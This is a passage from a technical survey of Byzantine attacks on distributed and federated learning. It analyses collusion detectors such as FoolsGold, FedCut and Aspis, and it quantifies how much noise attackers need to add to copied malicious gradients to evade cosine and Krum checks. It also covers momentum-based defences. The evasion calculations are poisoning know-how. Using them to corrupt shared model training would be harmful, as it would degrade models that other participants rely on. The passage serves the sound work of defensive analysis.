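Most of these detectors use cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so attackers cannot disguise copies by rescaling them.

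Suppose two attackers start from the same vector u and add noise e₁ and e₂. Each noise vector is r times as long as u, and is perpendicular to u and to the other. (Independent random noise is very nearly perpendicular in a model with many parameters.) The only part of the inner product that is not zero is ⟨u, u⟩ = ‖u‖². By Pythagoras, each noisy copy has length ‖u‖ · √(1 + r²). Hence

cos(u + e₁, u + e₂) = 1/(1 + r²).

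| Noise r, relative to the shared vector | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 |

The same formula describes honest workers that sample from the same data. Their shared vector is the true gradient, and the noise comes from their random batches. A high cosine therefore shows only that two vectors have little noise relative to what they share, which can also be true of honest gradients.

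For example, suppose that with batches of 50 images the noise is twice as long as the true gradient, so that the cosine between two honest workers' gradients is about 0.2. Batches of 800 images would cut the noise to a quarter and raise the cosine to 0.8. Worker momentum has a similar effect. If each worker sends a running average that keeps 90% of its old value every round, and the true gradient changes slowly, the noise shrinks to about 23% of its original length and the cosine rises to 0.83. Heterogeneity, by contrast, keeps honest gradients apart however large the batches are.

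### FoolsGold

FoolsGold is the defence that Fung and colleagues designed against sybils, which are false identities under one attacker's control. It doesn't need to know f. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each worker has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine between every pair of these sums. It can restrict the comparison to the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
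3. It records vᵢ, the highest cosine between worker i and any other worker.
4. It "pardons" workers that merely resemble a more suspicious one. When scoring worker i, it multiplies the cosine with worker j by vᵢ/vⱼ if vⱼ is larger than vᵢ.
5. It gives each worker a weight α equal to 1 minus its highest remaining cosine, and divides all the weights by the largest.
6. It replaces α by ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. A weight below about 0.38 becomes 0, and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.
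7. It multiplies each worker's latest update by the worker's weight and adds the results to the model.

Suppose attackers A and B have a cosine of 0.95 with each other. Honest worker C has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, and honest worker D has a cosine of 0.1 with everyone. Pardoning reduces C's cosine with each attacker to 0.5 × 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.26. After step 5, the weights are about 0.05 for A and B, 0.75 for C and 1 for D. Step 6 changes them to 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D.

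Workers that send exact copies in every round have a cosine of 1, so their weight is 0 regardless of their number. In a mimic attack, the copied honest worker also gets a weight of 0, and pardoning cannot help because that worker's highest cosine equals the attackers'. Comparing sums also works only if the same workers attack throughout. Xie and colleagues chose new attackers at random in every round of their experiments, so each worker's sum would have mixed honest and malicious gradients.

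Adding up updates is also why FoolsGold relies on heterogeneous data. If the true gradient keeps roughly the same direction, summing 100 rounds makes the relative noise ten times smaller. Honest workers with the same kind of data and r = 3 would have a cosine of 0.1 in one round but about 0.92 between their sums. The division in step 5 compensates for this only if all honest workers are about equally similar. If the most distinctive worker has a weight of 0.10 and two honest workers with a cosine of 0.97 each have a weight of 0.03, the division raises these weights to 1 and 0.3, and step 6 reduces the 0.3 to 0.

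Fung and colleagues acknowledged this reliance and tested it on MNIST and on photographs of faces. They used 10 honest workers and 5 sybils, and the sybils trained on images of one class labelled as another. The workers' data ranged from a single class each to a uniform sample of all classes, and in every combination the attack succeeded on less than 1% of the targeted images. This is encouraging, but by default the experiments compared only the current round's updates, so the honest workers' sums could not converge.

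FoolsGold also withstood 990 sybils against 10 honest workers on MNIST. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no other attacker to resemble. In one such test, on records of network intrusions, the server penalised an honest worker for resembling the attacker. The attackers in all these tests corrupted their training data. The paper appeared before Fall of Empires and ALIE, so its results provide little evidence about either attack.

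### A fixed threshold

*A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler test. A worker's colluding score is the number of other workers whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its own, and the server rejects every worker whose score is above zero. (The printed formula also compares each worker with itself, which would reject everyone, but this is presumably a slip.) The other three parts of the defence select workers with good records, remove outliers, and use a neural network to repair updates that look slightly corrupted.

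By the cosine formula, honest updates become this similar whenever the noise is less than half the gradient's length, although Wan and colleagues argue that they never do, even when all workers have the same kind of data. This evidently did not happen often in their experiments. With 50 workers, 15 of them ALIE attackers, and the same kind of data for all, their defence reached 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.9% for the plain average without an attack. Each worker trained for three passes over its own 1,000 to 1,500 images, which probably made honest updates differ more than single gradients on large batches would.

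Honest workers are most likely to be wrongly rejected early in training, when the gradient is largest relative to the noise. All workers take part in the first ten rounds so that the server can start keeping records and assess them. An honest worker that the server wrongly rejects in these rounds is less likely to be selected later.

An attacker could also cause false positives deliberately. The honest average has very little noise, so its cosine with an honest gradient is about 1/√(1 + r²), which is higher than the cosine between two honest gradients. At r = 0.7, honest workers have a cosine of 0.67 with each other and pass the test. If one attacker sends the honest average, its cosine with each of them is about 0.82, and the server rejects that attacker and every honest worker. The server then aggregates only the remaining attackers' vectors, provided these are not too similar to each other.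 Wan and colleagues did not test this attack.

The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with 15 attackers among 50 workers and moderately heterogeneous data. The plain average reached 75.5% without an attack.

| Attack | Full defence (%) | Without the colluding score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| Fall of Empires | 74.0 | 71.7 |
| Label flipping | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| Sign flipping | 73.4 | 73.3 |

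The colluding score helps against the two attacks that use copies, as expected, but the other three parts provide most of the protection. Without the score, the defence still reached 68.6% under ALIE, compared with 50.5% for the median and 10% for Krum. The result for Fall of Empires is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues do not report ε. They say they followed the recommendation in the original paper, but that paper, by Xie and colleagues, tested several values with very different effects.

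They also did not test the optimised attacks of Fang and colleagues or of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, although they describe both as collusion. The colluding score should detect these attacks in their published form, because the malicious vectors are identical or nearly identical. Changing the attack factor to stay close to the honest gradients doesn't make the copies less similar to each other.

### Dense groups

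A server can also look for vectors that are unusually close together. In the earlier example with nine workers and one parameter, the average distance to the two nearest neighbours is 0 for each of the attackers' three copies of −0.1 and at least 0.06 for every honest value. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) describe a density-based defence of this kind in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. They rate its accuracy as close to that of training without attackers when fewer than half the workers are malicious and all workers have the same kind of data, but they give no figures for particular attacks. They also note that it does not account for attackers who do not collude.

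*FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) looks for groups of workers without fixing a threshold in advance. The server builds a graph that links every pair of workers i and j with weight exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²/2s²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It chooses s and the number of groups by looking for the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of the normalised weight matrix. It then uses the current and earlier rounds to divide the workers into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, and averages the vectors from the largest group.

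With 70 honest workers and 30 attackers who all send a vector of ones, this method finds two groups. In a mimic attack, where the 30 attackers copy one honest worker, it finds 70. One group contains the attackers and the worker they copied, and each of the other 69 honest workers is in a group of its own because their gradients are much less alike than the copies. When there are more groups than half the number of workers, the server treats every group with several members as colluders. The 31 equal vectors are easy to find, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call a mimic attacker's update "indistinguishable" from a legitimate one, which is true of one copy on its own. The server cannot tell which of the 31 workers is honest, and FedCut cuts that worker off with the rest.

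On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, FedCut lost less than 3% of accuracy against ALIE, the mimic attack and Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean. K-means, a standard method that sorts the workers into two clusters, also lost less than 3%, while the median lost more than 10% against ALIE and Fang and colleagues' attack. Attackers are evidently not hard to find when they form one tight group, but they are harder to find when they split into several groups, where k-means lost more than 10%.

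Gu and colleagues show the reason with a simulation of ten honest values around 0.1 and eight malicious ones. The output of k-means had the right sign in 99% of runs when all eight attackers sent values near −2, but in only 3.5% when four sent values near −2 and four near 4. FedCut's output had the right sign in at least 99% of runs in both cases. The comparison doesn't include Fall of Empires.

### Two opposite assumptions

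Krum and the density check both measure how close a vector's nearest neighbours are, but Krum selects the vector with the closest neighbours, while the density check rejects vectors whose neighbours are too close. In the nine-worker example, Krum returns −0.1 for the same reason that a density check would reject it. Outlier filters assume that honest vectors are close together and malicious ones far away, whereas collusion filters assume that the malicious vectors are close together.

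Each kind of filter fails when the other's assumption holds. A collusion filter accepts a huge vector from a lone attacker. An outlier filter can remove honest workers, as Fung and colleagues found when they ran Multi-Krum with heterogeneous data and sybils whose updates varied less than those of honest workers. Wan and colleagues argue that combining the two doesn't solve the problem, because both filters assess a vector by its similarity relative to the others, and one of them will always reject honest workers. They therefore use a fixed threshold for collusion and keep relative comparisons for outliers.

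Combining defences can work in particular cases. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker, against five sybils and a separate lone attacker on MNIST. Together the defences stopped both attacks, while each alone stopped only one. The Four-Pronged Defense reached 73.5% on CIFAR-10 when half the attackers used ALIE and the other half flipped labels, about the same as against either attack alone.

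Even so, attackers can avoid sending vectors that are too similar or too far away by adding noise to their copies, or by not coordinating at all. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) proposes an attack in which each compromised device shifts its own honest update in a malicious direction, using only what it can observe locally. The resulting vectors still reflect the natural differences between the devices' data. Mouri and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences.

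### Giving several workers the same data

If the server owns the training data, it can arrange for honest workers to send equal vectors. It splits each batch into pieces, sends each piece to several workers, and compares their answers. Honest workers who process the same piece should agree exactly, so disagreement is what reveals an attacker. (In practice, rounding can differ between processors, and the server may have to tolerate tiny differences.)

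If each piece goes to 2f + 1 workers, the honest ones always have a majority, and the server recovers exactly the gradient it would have had without attackers. DRACO, an early scheme, works this way, but it requires a lot of computation. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, 11 workers have to process each piece.

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) introduced *Aspis*, a scheme that uses fewer copies. It usually has one piece for every possible set of three workers, which makes 35 pieces for 7 workers. The server links two workers in a graph if they agree on every piece they share, so all the honest workers are linked to each other. If attackers return wrong answers for everything, no honest worker is linked to them. The largest fully linked group then consists of the honest workers, and the server can ignore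 everyone else.

Attackers can do better by colluding. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 are attackers. They return the same wrong vector for the piece that only they hold and for any piece where they outvote worker 4, 5 or 6, but they answer correctly on any piece that worker 7 also holds. The graph then contains two fully linked groups of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server cannot tell which is honest. It falls back on a majority vote for each piece, which the attackers win on 10 of the 35 pieces, and then applies a robust rule such as the median.

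Here, the attackers need identical answers to win. If two attackers and one honest worker hold the same piece, the two matching wrong answers outvote the correct one. If the attackers added different noise to their answers, as they might to evade a cosine test, no answer would have a majority. The attackers would also lose their links to each other, and the server could identify the honest group.

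The attackers' share of the pieces is smaller in larger groups of workers. With 15 workers, 4 attackers can corrupt at most 28 of 455 pieces, or 6%, compared with 27% of the vectors if each worker has its own data. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with 15 workers, 2 or 4 of whom used ALIE. With the median as the final rule, Aspis ended at least 35% more accurate on average than both the median without redundancy and DETOX, a scheme that divides the workers into fixed groups of three. Four attackers can control two of DETOX's five groups, and so 40% of the gradients, by placing two attackers in each. Aspis also did better than both under Fall of Empires, and its advantage grew with the number of attackers.

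This protection requires three times as much computation. With 15 workers, the batch size also has to be a multiple of 455, and large batches can slow training or make the final model less accurate on new data. The method is unsuitable for federated learning, where the server has no data to hand out.

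## How much noise makes malicious gradients distinct, and how much harm remains?

Each attacker i can evade a check for identical gradients by adding its own noise to the shared vector and sending u + ξᵢ. Any noise is enough to evade a search for exact duplicates, but evading detectors that measure similarity takes more, and with enough noise the attack itself may stop working.

### How much noise does a detector require?

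By the cosine formula, 1/(1 + r²), the similarity of two noisy copies falls below 0.8 once each attacker's noise is more than half as long as u. That noise can be very small, because u can be very short. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses Fall of Empires with ε = 0.1, which makes u equal to −0.1v̄, so the noise only has to be more than 5% as long as the honest average.

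A stricter server could set its threshold just above the similarity of honest workers. To pass, attackers must add noise that is as long relative to u as the honest noise is relative to v̄. If u = −εv̄, their noise must be ε times as long as the honest noise. For example, if the honest noise is twice as long as v̄, honest gradients have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Attackers who send −0.1v̄ reach the same cosine by adding noise a tenth as long as the honest noise, and no threshold on the cosine can then separate them from honest workers.

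ALIE attackers need much more noise because their shared vector u is longer. With z = 1, u is v̄ − σ. The length of σ is about R, the typical distance between an honest gradient and v̄, and σ is usually close to perpendicular to v̄. If R is twice the length of v̄, u is therefore about 1.12R long. The attackers then need noise of about 0.56R to bring the cosine similarity between their gradients below 0.8, and about 2.24R to make their gradients as dissimilar as honest ones.

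Detectors that use distances are harder to evade with a short u. If the attackers add independent noise of length ρ, two attackers are about √2·ρ apart, while two honest workers, whose noise has length R, are about √2·R apart. The attackers therefore need noise almost as long as the honest noise to look ordinary, however short u is.

Attackers can also coordinate their noise. If one sends u + ξ and another sends u − ξ, their cosine is

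(1 − r²)/(1 + r²),

which falls below 0.8 when the noise is only a third as long as u. When the noise is as long as u, the two vectors are perpendicular, and with more noise they point broadly apart.

### Averages and medians

The average of the attackers' vectors is

u + (ξ₁ + … + ξ_f)/f.

If the noise vectors are independent, the second term has length ρ/√f. For example, when 12 of 25 workers send −10v̄, the plain average is −4.28v̄. If each attacker adds noise half as long as its vector, the average also contains noise about 0.69 times as long as v̄. This noise does little to protect the model, because it is about a sixth as long as the harmful part and nearly perpendicular to it. If the attackers choose noise that sums to zero, the average is the same as with identical vectors.

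In each coordinate, the noise can change the median by at most the largest noise that any attacker adds there, because if no value in a list changes by more than δ, neither does the kth smallest value. Suppose three honest workers send −1, 2 and 5, and two attackers both send 0.5, so the median is 0.5. If the attackers send 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the median becomes 0.75, a change of 0.25, which equals the noise. The same bound holds for the trimmed mean, but not for the average of the values closest to the median, where a tiny change can decide which values the server keeps.

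Often the noise does not reduce the harm. In this example, attackers who want to push the median below every honest value can send −20 and −30 instead of two identical values, and the output is still −1.

### Krum

Krum is harder to attack with noisy copies, because it selects copies far from the honest gradients only when the copies are close to each other. Noise moves them apart and raises their scores, which makes Krum less likely to select them.

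We can extend the earlier rough calculation for models with many parameters. As before, L is the distance between u and v̄. Assume that all honest noise has length R, all malicious noise has length ρ, and the noise vectors are perpendicular to each other and to v̄. The squared distances are then:

- 2ρ² between two attackers,
- 2R² between two honest workers,
- L² + R² + ρ² between an attacker and an honest worker.

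In the worst case that Krum allows, n − 2f = 3, each score counts f + 1 neighbours. An attacker's neighbours are the other f − 1 attackers and two honest workers, so its score is

2(f − 1)ρ² + 2(L² + R² + ρ²) = 2fρ² + 2L² + 2R².

The honest score depends on how far away the attackers are. If u is so close to v̄ that L² + ρ² is less than R², an honest worker's nearest neighbours are the f attackers and one honest worker. Its score exceeds an attacker's by

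f(R² − ρ²) + (f − 2)L².

With two or more attackers, the second term is never negative, and the first is positive as long as the attackers' noise is shorter than the honest noise. If u is farther away, an honest worker's neighbours are all honest, its score is 2(f + 1)R², and the difference is

2f(R² − ρ²) − 2L².

In both cases, Krum selects a malicious vector if

ρ² < R² − L²/f.

For other numbers of workers, the same reasoning gives

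L < √(R² − ρ²) · √((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)),

which is the earlier limit with R² replaced by R² − ρ². Noise a tenth as long as the honest noise lowers the limit on L by 0.5%, and noise half as long lowers it by 13%.

The table applies these formulas to 25 workers, 11 of them attackers, with honest noise twice as long as v̄. All lengths are in units of R, the length of the honest noise.

| Attack | Noise for a cosine of 0.8 | Noise for the honest cosine, 0.2 | Most noise with which Krum still selects an attacker |
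|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Empires, ε = 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Fall of Empires, ε = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Fall of Empires, ε = 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| ALIE, z = 1 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 0.95 |

All four attacks can therefore get past both Krum and a fixed threshold of 0.8. The two shorter versions of Fall of Empires also easily get past a threshold just above the honest cosine, but the ε = 1 version narrowly fails and ALIE clearly fails.

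Noise is a bigger problem for a small group of attackers. With two ALIE attackers among 51 workers, Krum accepts exact copies up to a shift of about 1.02 standard deviations. If the attackers must also keep their cosine similarity below 0.8, the limit falls to about 0.88.

The last column is only approximate. Near the limit, honest and malicious vectors have almost equal scores, so variation among the honest scores may decide which vector Krum returns. The calculation also fails if most of the noise lies in a few directions. It is more reliable when the attackers need only a small part of the noise that Krum allows, as in the first row.

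When Krum selects a noisy copy, the noise barely changes the step's component along the gradient. Suppose an attacker sends −0.1v̄ plus random noise 0.2 times as long as v̄, in a model with a million parameters. Without the noise, the inner product of the attacker's vector with v̄ is −0.1‖v̄‖². The noise typically changes this by only 0.2‖v̄‖²/√1,000,000, or 0.0002‖v̄‖², so the step still goes uphill.

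### The one-dimensional example with noise

In the Krum example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. If the attackers instead send −0.099, −0.100 and −0.101, each score still uses four neighbours.

| Value | Squared distances to the four nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.099 | 0.000001 + 0.000004 + 0.009801 + 0.014161 | 0.02397 |
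| −0.100 | 0.000001 + 0.000001 + 0.010000 + 0.014400 | 0.02440 |
| −0.101 | 0.000001 + 0.000004 + 0.010201 + 0.014641 | 0.02485 |
| 0 (best honest value) | 0.000400 + 0.009801 + 0.010000 + 0.010201 | 0.03040 |

Krum returns −0.099, so the attack loses only 1% of its strength even though no two gradients are equal. The selected gradient's score is slightly lower than the exact copies' score of 0.0244, because −0.099 is closer to the honest values.

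With more noise, this preference for values near the honest ones begins to affect the result. If the attackers send −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15, Krum returns −0.05, which scores 0.0199, compared with 0.0325 for the honest value 0. The step still has the wrong sign but is only half as long. In a model with many parameters, random noise rarely points towards the honest gradients, so this effect should be much smaller.

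### Leaving one vector without noise

One attacker can send exactly u while the others send noisy copies. The distance from u to each copy is then ρ, while two noisy copies are √2·ρ apart, so Krum can select u at a higher ρ than if every attacker added noise. With 11 attackers among 25 workers and u at a distance of 2R from v̄, Krum selects a malicious vector only if ρ is below 0.80R when every attacker adds noise. If one attacker adds none, ρ can be as high as 1.18R.

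Vectors close to the honest average don't need the support. By the earlier calculation for a lone attacker, Krum tends to select a single vector with no noise of its own if L is less than R. L is 0.55R and 0.75R in the first two rows of the table, so both meet this condition. One attacker could send −0.1v̄ while the others sent ordinary honest gradients, and the server would find no suspicious similarity between them. A ban on repetition therefore protects Krum mainly against vectors farther from v̄ than a typical honest gradient.

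### Noisy copies in published attacks

Few experiments directly compare exact and noisy copies. The closest is by Fang and colleagues, whose attack on Krum uses one exact vector and supporting noisy vectors that are, by default, within a distance of 0.01 of it.

Fang and colleagues varied this distance for logistic regression on MNIST. The attack worked over a wide range of distances and did more damage at smaller ones. This agrees with the calculation above, since noise raises the attackers' scores. They do not report a run with exact copies, so the experiment does not show how much weaker the attack is with noise than without it.

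Their main results limit how much more harm exact copies could have done. With the default distance, their full-knowledge attack raised Krum's error from 0.16 to 0.91 for a neural network on Fashion-MNIST. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.90, so exact copies could hardly have made the model less useful. For logistic regression on MNIST, the error rose from 0.14 to 0.80, which leaves a little more room for exact copies to do further harm.

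However, a distance of 0.01 may not have made the copies very dissimilar. The logistic regression model has about 7,850 parameters, and the attack moves each of them by the same amount λ, so the shared update has length λ√7,850, or about 89λ. Even if every supporting vector were at the full distance of 0.01, the cosine similarity between them would be below 0.8 only if λ were less than about 0.0002. Fang and colleagues do not report λ, so a cosine test might still detect the copies, even though a search for exact duplicates would not.

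Against the median and the trimmed mean, their attackers send values that differ from one another, but the updates can also be similar. To push a positive parameter up, for example, each attacker draws a random value between the largest honest value and twice that value. If the honest workers' changes are small compared with the parameters themselves, the cosine between two such malicious updates is about 0.75. Attackers who cannot see the honest models instead draw values between three and four standard deviations from their estimate of the mean. Their updates are nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.99.

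An experiment labeled a "noise attack" may not test noisy copies of a shared malicious gradient. In the noise attack in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), attackers add random noise to honest gradients, with no shared harmful vector. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, so its Euclidean norm is about 500 in a model with a million parameters.

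### Noise that cancels

Fung and colleagues tested paired noise against their defence, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to workers with similar updates. Two attackers who want to send a₁ and a₂ send a₁ + ξ and a₂ − ξ instead. The sum is unchanged, so the noise cancels if the server gives both updates the same weight. Larger groups can use several perpendicular noise vectors and their negatives.

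The noise works best in parameters that affect neither the model's accuracy nor the attack. MNIST has many of these, because the edges of the images are almost always black. To counter this, FoolsGold can compare only the most influential parameters, and Fung and colleagues varied the share that it compared:

- With all the parameters, the attack succeeded.
- Below 10%, the attack rate fell to nearly zero.
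- At 1%, the model's accuracy also began to suffer, because honest workers started to look like colluders.

Weighting each parameter by its influence worked about as well as the best cut-off, without requiring the server to choose one. The experiment shows that attackers cannot always hide by adding noise to unimportant parameters. It provides less evidence about noise spread over the important ones, which would still make the attackers' gradients differ when the server compares only those parameters. The test also used a single-layer model, where a parameter's influence is easy to measure. For deep networks, FoolsGold considers only the last layer.

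Noise that cancels out across attackers can make them easier to detect. With only two attackers, the noise vectors are exact opposites, whereas independent honest noise vectors are nearly perpendicular. In larger groups, the noise vectors of any two attackers are less strongly opposed. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that two defences, Flame and MESAS, kept far fewer of the malicious updates from two attackers using cancelling noise than from four. The evidence is clearer for Flame, because MESAS rejected two attackers about as often when they added no noise.

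Attackers can also split the shared vector into perpendicular parts, which *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu et al., 2019) mentions as a way around FoolsGold. Suppose two attackers each want to send (−2, −2). If one sends (−4, 0) and the other (0, −4), their cosine similarity is zero and their average is still (−2, −2). The split doesn't weaken the attack under plain averaging, but it would weaken an attack on the median, since only one attacker now pushes in each coordinate.

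Zhao and colleagues argue that perpendicular noise would make the model much less accurate, and so make the attack easier to detect with their defence, in which workers test the updates on their own data. Their paper does not measure this. Noise that sums to zero does not change the average of all the updates, but their server first averages small groups of updates and has workers test each group's model. In their example, with 50 updates in ten groups, two attackers with opposite noise land in the same group only about 8% of the time. The noise would therefore usually remain in the models workers test, although it might be too small to notice if u is short.

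### Similarity over many rounds

A server can force attackers to add more noise by summing each worker's updates over many rounds. If the attackers send the same u for T rounds with fresh noise each time, each sum contains Tu, but the noise grows only by a factor of √T. To keep the cosine between any two attackers' sums below 0.8, the noise in every round must be more than 0.5√T times as long as u.

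After 100 rounds, the required noise is five times the length of u. For −0.1v̄, that is only half the length of v̄, which is well within Krum's limit in the example above. For ALIE with z = 1, the required noise exceeds Krum's limit after three rounds. But the sums of honest workers with the same kind of data also grow more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.8 after 16 rounds in this example.

Attackers could avoid this averaging if each reused its own noise vector in every round. Their sums would then stay as dissimilar as their individual updates, but each attacker would drift away from the honest workers in its own direction. A defence that measures drift could detect this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use such a defence against ALIE and find that the attackers' accumulated vectors move linearly away from the honest median until they cross the defence's threshold. Fresh noise in each round would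 not hide this drift either, because over T rounds the accumulated shift grows with T and the accumulated noise only with √T.

Fung and colleagues tested whether keeping a long history of updates helps FoolsGold, using five attackers on MNIST. The attackers mixed honest examples into their data and used batches of a single image, which made their updates vary greatly from round to round. FoolsGold stopped the attack only when it used this history.

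Fung and colleagues also designed an attack for a server that keeps such a record. The attackers measure the similarity of their accumulated updates. They send harmful updates only while this similarity is below a chosen limit, and otherwise send cancelling noise. In a test with two attackers on MNIST, FoolsGold detected the attack whenever the limit was above 0.27. A lower limit avoids detection, but the attackers send harmful updates less often and need more workers to have the same effect. With a limit of 0.01, they would need at least ten workers for every honest worker whose data opposes the attack, whereas under plain averaging they only need to outnumber those honest workers. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough false identities could still defeat FoolsGold in this way.

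## Which defences withstand these attacks?

Both ALIE's shift and the distance attackers can push the median or Krum grow with σ, the standard deviation of the honest gradients. Bringing the honest gradients closer together therefore weakens these attacks. Larger batches reduce σ, but cutting it to 23% of its original size takes 19 times as many images per worker in every round. Worker momentum can achieve the same reduction with almost no extra computation.

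### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)vₜ, with m₀ = 0,

where vₜ is the worker's gradient in round t and β is a number between 0 and 1. Written out, the average is

mₜ = (1 − β)(vₜ + βvₜ₋₁ + β²vₜ₋₂ + …).

Suppose the model stays fixed, so that every vₜ has the same expectation, and that the noise in each round is independent with variance σ². After many rounds, the weights add up to 1, so the expectation of mₜ is the true gradient. Its variance is

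(1 − β)²σ²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

For β = 0.9, the variance falls to 1/19 of σ² and the standard deviation to 23% of σ. For β = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 7% of σ.

With momentum at β = 0.9, ALIE with the same z moves the gradient only 23% as far as it does without momentum. If 12 of 25 workers are attackers and the noise is normal, they can reverse the expected median in any coordinate where the true gradient is below 1.67σ without momentum, but only below 0.38σ with it. For Krum, if the norm of the batch noise is twice that of the honest average, the rough formula L < √f · R implies that 11 attackers among 25 workers could make Krum select −εv̄ for any ε up to about 5.6. This limit falls to about 0.5 with β = 0.9, and with β = 0.99 Krum should reject every vector that points backwards.

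Many training programs already use momentum, but they apply it at the server, which averages the aggregation rule's outputs over time. This is equivalent to averaging at the workers when the rule is the plain average, but not when it is a robust rule. Suppose two honest workers send −1 and 3 in one round and 3 and −1 in the next, while an attacker sends −100 both times. The median is −1 in each round, so averaging the outputs gives −1. If the workers average their own gradients first, both honest workers send 1, and the median is 1.

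The variance formula overstates the benefit in two situations. In the first few rounds there is little to average, so after ten rounds momentum reduces the noise about as much as averaging ten gradients would, whether β is 0.9 or 0.99. The formula also overstates the benefit when the model has moved so far that older gradients no longer point in the right direction. The mean age of the gradients in the running average is 9 rounds for β = 0.9 and 99 rounds for β = 0.99. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, show that momentum helps when successive gradients point in similar directions, but that it can increase the noise relative to the gradient when the model's path curves, as it does near a minimum. They recommend the highest β and the lowest learning rate that do not harm training without attackers, since a lower learning rate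 makes successive gradients more alike.

Variance reduction deals with stale gradients more directly. In the version that Cutkosky and Orabona proposed in 2019, a worker computes the gradient of its current batch twice, at the new model and at the previous one, and sends

mₜ = vₜ(xₜ) + β(mₜ₋₁ − vₜ(xₜ₋₁)).

The difference between the two gradients corrects the old average for the model's last step. Calculating both gradients doubles the computation, and the correction is only useful if a small step changes each batch's gradient slightly.

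### Momentum against ALIE and Fall of Empires

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared momentum at the server with momentum at the workers in 440 training runs. On MNIST they used 51 workers and β = 0.9, and on CIFAR-10 they used 25 workers and β = 0.99. The attacks were ALIE with z = 1.5 and Fall of Empires with ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Attack | Attackers | Effect of moving momentum to the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
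| MNIST | ALIE | 24 of 51 | About 5 points more accuracy |
| MNIST | ALIE | 12 of 51 | With Bulyan, the loss fell from about 15% to 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ALIE | 5 of 25 | Up to 50 points more accuracy, with the median |
| MNIST | Fall of Empires | 24 of 51 | 15 to 25 points more with the median, no consistent gain with Krum |
| CIFAR-10 | Fall of Empires | 11 of 25 | A clear gain with the median, no consistent gain with Krum |

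Fall of Empires did little harm to Krum when only a quarter of the workers were attackers, even without worker momentum. This is probably because the "Krum" in these experiments was Multi-Krum, which averages the n − f − 2 best-scoring vectors. With 5 attackers among 25 workers, the server averages 18 vectors. If these include all five copies of −0.1v̄, the output is still about (13 − 0.5)v̄/18, or 0.69v̄. With 11 attackers, the server averages 12 vectors, of which only one may be honest. The output is then about (1 − 1.1)v̄/12, or slightly below zero.

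Momentum changes this calculation only if it reduces the noise enough that Krum stops selecting the copies. By the rough formula, the noise in honest workers' gradients must be less than about a third as long as the gradient with 11 attackers among 25 workers, and less than about a quarter as long with 24 among 51. If the batch noise were twice as long as the gradient, the β = 0.9 used on MNIST would not reduce it enough. The β = 0.99 used on CIFAR-10 could, but only if the gradient stayed nearly constant for hundreds of rounds.

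Momentum also helped far more than the theory of the time could explain. The original guarantee for Krum requires the noise to be small relative to the gradient. In 394 of the 400 runs with attackers, El-Mhamdi and colleagues did not see this condition hold at any step.

### Resilient averaging and centered clipping

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, provided a guarantee that doesn't depend on this condition. They call a rule resilient averaging if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

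‖Aggr − v̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (the largest distance between two vectors in S).

Suppose f of the n workers are Byzantine and the honest workers all send the same vector. For any f < n/2, the median, trimmed mean, mean around the median, geometric median and a variant of Krum all return that vector. Minimum diameter averaging does too. It averages the n − f vectors with the smallest maximum distance between any two of them.

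The proof also relies on worker momentum. When workers have the same kind of data, their momentums move closer together as β approaches 1, so the permitted error shrinks. But a higher β also makes the momentums lag further behind the true gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues balance the two effects by setting β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the model moves. They prove that the expected squared length of the gradient falls towards zero at a rate of 1/√T, as long as attackers are a minority. The required learning rate is small, only about 0.008/L for β = 0.9.

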